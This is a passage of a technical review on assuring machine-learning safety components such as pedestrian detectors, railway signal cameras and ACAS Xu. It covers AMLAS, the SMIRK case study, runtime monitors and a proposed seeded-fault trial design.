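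Railway companies have been cautious about how much they rely on such a system. *SNCF Rail Safety and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Delorme, 2019) proposed a camera for the French railway SNCF that would recognise signals and assist the driver. The first version would have safety integrity level 0, below the four levels for which functional safety standards set targets. The aim was still to reduce risk by a factor of at least 100.

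That aim is modest enough to test. If the camera misses at most 1 in 100 of the driver's errors, risk falls by a factor of at least 100, and 300 independent cases without a miss would support that rate with 95% confidence. But the driver must have made an error in each of those cases. Low sun could make both the driver and the camera misread a signal, so testing on 300 ordinary signals in good light would not be enough.

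### SafeML on street images

SafeML estimates whether a classifier is still reliable from the statistical distance between new inputs and trusted data. *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach in training autonomous driving vehicles*, by Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, tested SafeML using stored images on a computer, not a moving car. The trial was not independent, because Tavakoli Kolagari was one of SafeML's original developers. Silva Neto and colleagues' description of the study as an application of SafeML to an autonomous driving system by other researchers therefore needs correcting on both points.

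Bergler and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise labelled objects from 23 classes, which they cut out of the 93,000 street scenes in nuImages. Its accuracy was 99.7% in the training phase and averaged 91.1% across the classes on test images. They then measured the distance between the training and test images in each class and compared it with the accuracy for that class.

Bergler and colleagues report a correlation between accuracy and distance, and conclude that SafeML works on complex driving data. The clearest example is the class of movable barriers, which had the lowest accuracy, at 76%, and a large distance. This result is plausible because barriers come in many shapes. But with 23 classes, one extreme class can strongly affect a correlation, and the paper graphs the relationship without giving a coefficient.

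The design also makes the wrong comparison for evaluating a monitor. Both sets of images came from a random split of the same collection, which introduced no change in conditions. At best, the correlation shows that classes with larger distances are harder to recognise. A monitor in a car has to detect when one class, such as pedestrians, becomes harder to recognise over time. Testing this would take labelled images from before and after a known change, to measure the loss of accuracy.

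Bergler and colleagues adjusted the network's settings if accuracy on the test images was too low, so those images were not an independent test. They also set no threshold for an alarm, so nobody can count false alarms or missed changes, the two numbers an assessor needs most. Their program was too slow to run in real time.

### Aircraft in a closed loop

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks usually concern a single advisory, but the aircraft's safety depends on a sequence of them, because each turn changes the next inputs. In another case study listed in the review, Claviere and colleagues verified the networks in a closed loop with a model of the aircraft's motion. They proved 98.8% of the tested settings safe and left 1.2% undecided.

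This is the strongest applied result on formal verification, because the property concerns what happens to the aircraft and not just the network's output. However, the undecided 1.2% is a share of the tested settings, not of real encounters. The result also depends on the model of the aircraft's motion, which may not cover a pilot who responds late or an intruder that turns unexpectedly.

The ACAS Xu networks are small and unusually well suited to formal verification. Verifying a pedestrian detector in a closed loop would also require a model of how each movement of the car changes the camera image.

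### AMLAS and the emergency-braking safety case

The most complete worked examples follow AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at the University of York developed it, mainly for supervised learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
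2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model.
3. Set requirements for the data, collect the data and check them.
4. Train the model and test it on internal test data.
5. Verify the model on separate data, by formal verification, or both.
6. Integrate the model into the system, test it there and monitor it in use.

Each AMLAS stage has a template for part of the safety case, which the team fills in with its own evidence. Data assessment corresponds to stage 3, and generality of response to stages 4 and 5. Formal verification belongs to stage 5, but a team can complete AMLAS without it. Paterson and colleagues consider current formal methods unable to handle the large networks in many industrial products. Stage 6 includes monitoring and repeated testing after updates, but no schedule of new proofs.

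Picardi, Paterson and colleagues' *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* describes an earlier version of the method, in which a separate assurance team receives the verification data and looks for rare and difficult cases.

#### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system for country roads. The system runs only in a simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to determine whether an object is a pedestrian. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes at full power.

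A workshop identified two hazards with SMIRK. It could miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract the braking. To reduce this second risk, Borg and colleagues added a monitor that rejects images unlike the training data.

They set these limits for objects that the radar expects the car to reach within four seconds:

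- at least 93% accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 metres
- at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres
- no pedestrian missed in more than one frame out of five, in 99% of five-frame sequences
- a position error of at most 50 centimetres
- at least 10 images processed per second

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked it by experiment. This is a practical way to start, but an assessor would want a figure traceable to the hazard.

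The sequence requirement is stricter than the single-frame limit and closer to the hazard. If the detector misses 7% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of two or more misses in five frames is 4.2%, but the sequence requirement allows only 1%. To meet it, the detector could miss no more than about 3.3% of frames. Even that may be too many if misses come in runs, for example because a person stays behind a bush for half a second.

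The false-positive limit is also less strict than it looks. If a traffic cone stays on a collision course for four seconds, the camera records 40 images. If errors are independent and occur at the permitted rate, the chance of at least one false positive in those images is 3.9%. Whether the car then brakes depends on how many positive images the braking software requires.

Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data requirements. Reviewers first worked alone and then compared their findings, and the team used the overlap to estimate how much work remained. The simplest form of this method, called capture–recapture, estimates the total number of problems as:

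(problems found by A × problems found by B) ÷ problems found by both

If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to notice, because both reviewers then tend to find the same easy ones.

The finished safety case contains the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS requires. Borg and colleagues published it with the software and 185 gigabytes of labelled images, so anyone can examine the argument. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not designed the method. It is good evidence that an outside team can follow the stages. It also gives an idea of the effort involved, since a two-year project involving six organisations produced a safety case for one braking function in a deliberately simple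 environment.

The SMIRK case study is much weaker evidence about real roads, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found that a simulator is a particularly poor source of negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians). Real roads contain many strange objects that nobody thought to model, and these are the most likely to cause false braking.

SMIRK covers the first two steps of the procedure well. Borg and colleagues chose testing over formal verification because testing methods are more mature for this type of network. The monitor checks images while the system runs, but there was no release, no later change and no proof to repeat.

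### Evidence from use and from longer programmes

#### A system in clinical use

Paterson and colleagues list other applications of AMLAS, including a satellite system for wildfire alerts and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. The sepsis system uses reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about supervised components.

The most informative example is a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples. By 2025, it was in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not identified. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map of the sample. That result would pass a test of classification accuracy, but a doctor who relied on the map could underestimate the extent of the cancer.

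The discovery led the team to revise its hazard analysis. This evidence from service supports returning to the safety case after release. But the team did not repeat a formal proof, and a scheduled proof of the old properties would not have revealed this problem, because none of those properties concerned the map. Paterson and colleagues still list as an open question how to monitor whether requirements and verification evidence remain valid through a system's life.

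#### Driverless trains

The German project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Its plan is closer to the full procedure than most. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which engineers check the data, train and test the model, and integrate it with the rest of the software. They then test the whole system in simulation, on the real hardware and on test tracks. An independent assessor reviews the safety case before release, and problems that monitoring finds in service start the next cycle.

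Field tests begin in shadow mode, in which the new model receives live data but does not control the train. Engineers can compare it with the current system on the same inputs. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the train had followed the new model's decisions, so the plan continues with tests in which the new model controls the train.

Zeller and colleagues explain that railway companies normally update safety software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. The project therefore aimed to automate as much of the cycle as possible. The 2023 paper is a plan, and it presents several of the necessary tools as unsolved problems, including how to describe the operating domain precisely enough for software to generate tests from it.

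Another approach avoids most of these questions by making a different component responsible for safety. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), the railway software company CLEARSY proposes that a learned model suggest an answer, such as that the track is clear, and that an independent controller check it against rules on the track's gauge, curvature and geometry. Safety then depends only on the controller, so its rules must catch every dangerous answer. A small obstacle between the rails might leave the visible geometry unchanged, and the developers would have to show that the controller can detect it too.

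#### Aviation research projects

EASA has run several joint projects on approving machine learning. The first CoDANN project, with the company Daedalean, studied a neural network that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway and focused on data and generalisation. ForMuLA, with Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to a network that predicts the remaining life of a mechanical part. MLEAP examined how to evaluate data, generalisation and robustness across several aviation applications.

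These projects have helped EASA write guidance, and they show that engineers from industry and a regulator can work through individual steps. But data assessment succeeded on the landing system and formal proof on the life predictor, so the projects do not show that a single team could apply both methods to the same component, or that formal proof would find anything data assessment had missed.

### The studies against the four steps

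Cheng and Yan's model car study, with its four re-verification cases, is still the closest thing to a trial of repeated formal verification. A blank cell in this table means the results above give no evidence on that step.

| Study or project | Data assessment | Generality of response | Formal verification | Repeated verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauerhof and colleagues, crossings | 14 requirements checked | Miss rates by size and visibility | | |
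| Boulineau, railway signals | Classification of data failures | | | |
| Bergler and colleagues, street images | | Accuracy for 23 classes | | Distance measures tried on stored images, with no new proof |
| Claviere and colleagues, ACAS Xu | | | 98.8% of tested settings proved safe | |
| Cheng and Yan, model car | | | Proof for the later layers | Four cases on a track |
| Borg and colleagues, SMIRK | Full data requirements and inspection | Tests in a simulator | | Monitor for unfamiliar images, with no new proof |
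| Prostate diagnosis | Part of AMLAS | Part of AMLAS | | Hazard analysis revised after use |
| safe.trAIn | Planned | Planned | | New tests and assessment planned after each update |
| EASA's projects | CoDANN and MLEAP | CoDANN and MLEAP | ForMuLA | |

Most of the studies provide evidence that people can carry out a step of the procedure. Gauerhof and colleagues and the prostate team also found faults. None compares failures in service with and without the procedure.

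### Why full trials are rare

A company's driving data may contain faces and number plates, and its list of failures could help competitors or people who sue it. Outside researchers therefore have to rely on public data such as JAAD, which may not match any real product. SMIRK avoids this problem by using a simulator, but its results apply only to the simulated world.

Case studies are also expensive. SMIRK took two years, even though it involved no formal verification and no real car. The German project KI-Absicherung, which aimed to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable, had 28 partners, according to Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*. Proposing a method costs far less. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024), for example, sets out a seven-step method for a hypothetical driverless light-rail system.

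The hardest problem is that good systems rarely fail. Suppose ordinary practice produces detectors that miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the procedure halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of encounters needed in each group is about:

7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) ÷ (0.0001 − 0.00005)² ≈ 470,000

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of success. A fleet with 100 such encounters a day would need almost 13 years for each group. If a radar independently catches 99% of the missed pedestrians, comparing whole-system failures needs 100 times as many encounters. Comparing injuries directly would take even longer, so a practical trial has to measure something that happens more often.

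### A trial of the whole procedure

Seeded faults are the most practical alternative. Independent engineers plant known faults in a component, and teams try to find them without knowing where they are. This measures the share of planted faults each method misses, which ordinary case studies cannot do.

Each team could receive the same pedestrian detector, its data, a description of the operating domain and a partial specification. One group of teams would follow the four steps, while the comparison group would use its normal safety practice. Both groups need the same number of hours and computing power. Otherwise the trial might only show that teams find more faults when they do extra work.

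| Step | Example of a planted fault | What a successful team would report |
|---|---|---|
| Data assessment | Frames from one drive in both the training and test sets | The test set is not independent |
| Generality of response | Nearly all training pedestrians on marked crossings | The detector misses more people elsewhere |
| Formal verification | A property whose limits are reversed, so that no input satisfies them | The proof covers an empty set |
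| Repeated verification | A compressed model installed after release in place of the verified file | The proof does not apply to the file in use |

The choice of faults could easily decide the result. If the designers plant only faults that match the four steps, the procedure is almost certain to do well. At least half of the faults should therefore come from real incident and defect records, chosen by people who do not know which methods the trial will compare. The organisers should also check that each planted fault changes the network's behaviour, because some changes to a network have no effect.

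The number of teams matters more than the number of faults, since one skilled team may find most of them. Suppose the comparison teams find 50% of the faults on average, the procedure raises this to 65%, and results within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference then requires about 16 teams in each group:

2 × 7.84 × (15 ÷ 15)² ≈ 16

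At 400 hours per team, 32 teams would need 12,800 hours, or about seven and a half person-years, which is expensive but possible for a consortium. Random assignment is important because companies that volunteer for a new procedure may already have better safety engineers.

A third group of 16 teams could do the data and generality checks but spend the formal verification time on more tests. This would show whether the proofs are worth the time they take for a large image network, which matters to many companies. The proofs might reveal very few faults that testing misses, or they might reveal the rare ones that matter most.

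Judges who do not know which method a team used should compare its report with the list of planted faults, and record false alarms and genuine faults that nobody planted. The overlap between teams in these unplanted faults would give a capture–recapture estimate of how many remain undetected.

#### From finding faults to safer behaviour

Teams should then have a fixed time to repair the detector. An independent group would test every repaired version on data the teams had not seen, and report separate miss rates for wheelchair users, partly hidden people and the other groups in the hazard analysis. A method that finds many faults but leads to poor repairs would do badly in this test.

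A network has to be tested together with the rest of the system. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used simulated driving to explore whether training a network further can make its safety monitor less effective. Suppose a detector originally makes 100 dangerous errors in a million encounters, and the monitor catches 90. After further training, the detector makes only 50, but they are harder to recognise and the monitor catches 30. Uncaught errors have doubled from 10 to 20, even though the detector has improved.

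#### Testing repeated verification

The organisers could test the fourth step by making changes after the teams have finished their safety cases. Over several months, they might tilt a camera, install an unverified model, widen a sensor's range or report a fault in the verifier. They should also include harmless changes, such as a new file name, to see whether teams waste time on them. They could do this with cars on a closed track without putting anybody at risk.

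For each change, the organisers would record whether the team noticed it, how long the team took to restrict the car, how many encounters happened before then, and when a valid new proof was available. They could compare teams that repeat verification every 90 days with teams that respond to triggers. These measures would give useful results within months.

A fleet could provide evidence from real roads in parallel by running two repaired detectors in shadow mode. Because both would process the same encounters, detecting a halving of a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 470,000 encounters in total, rather than 470,000 for each detector. Fewer would be needed if the detectors tend to miss the same pedestrians. People would still have to find the pedestrians both detectors missed, perhaps with another sensor and a random sample of the recordings.

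The organisers should publish the success criteria before the trial begins. They might require the procedure to find at least 10 percentage points more of the dangerous faults, with no increase in the miss rate for any group of pedestrians. They should also commit to publishing the result even if the procedure fails, and release the planted faults afterwards so that other teams can repeat the trial. Each repetition would need new faults, since later teams could look up the old ones.
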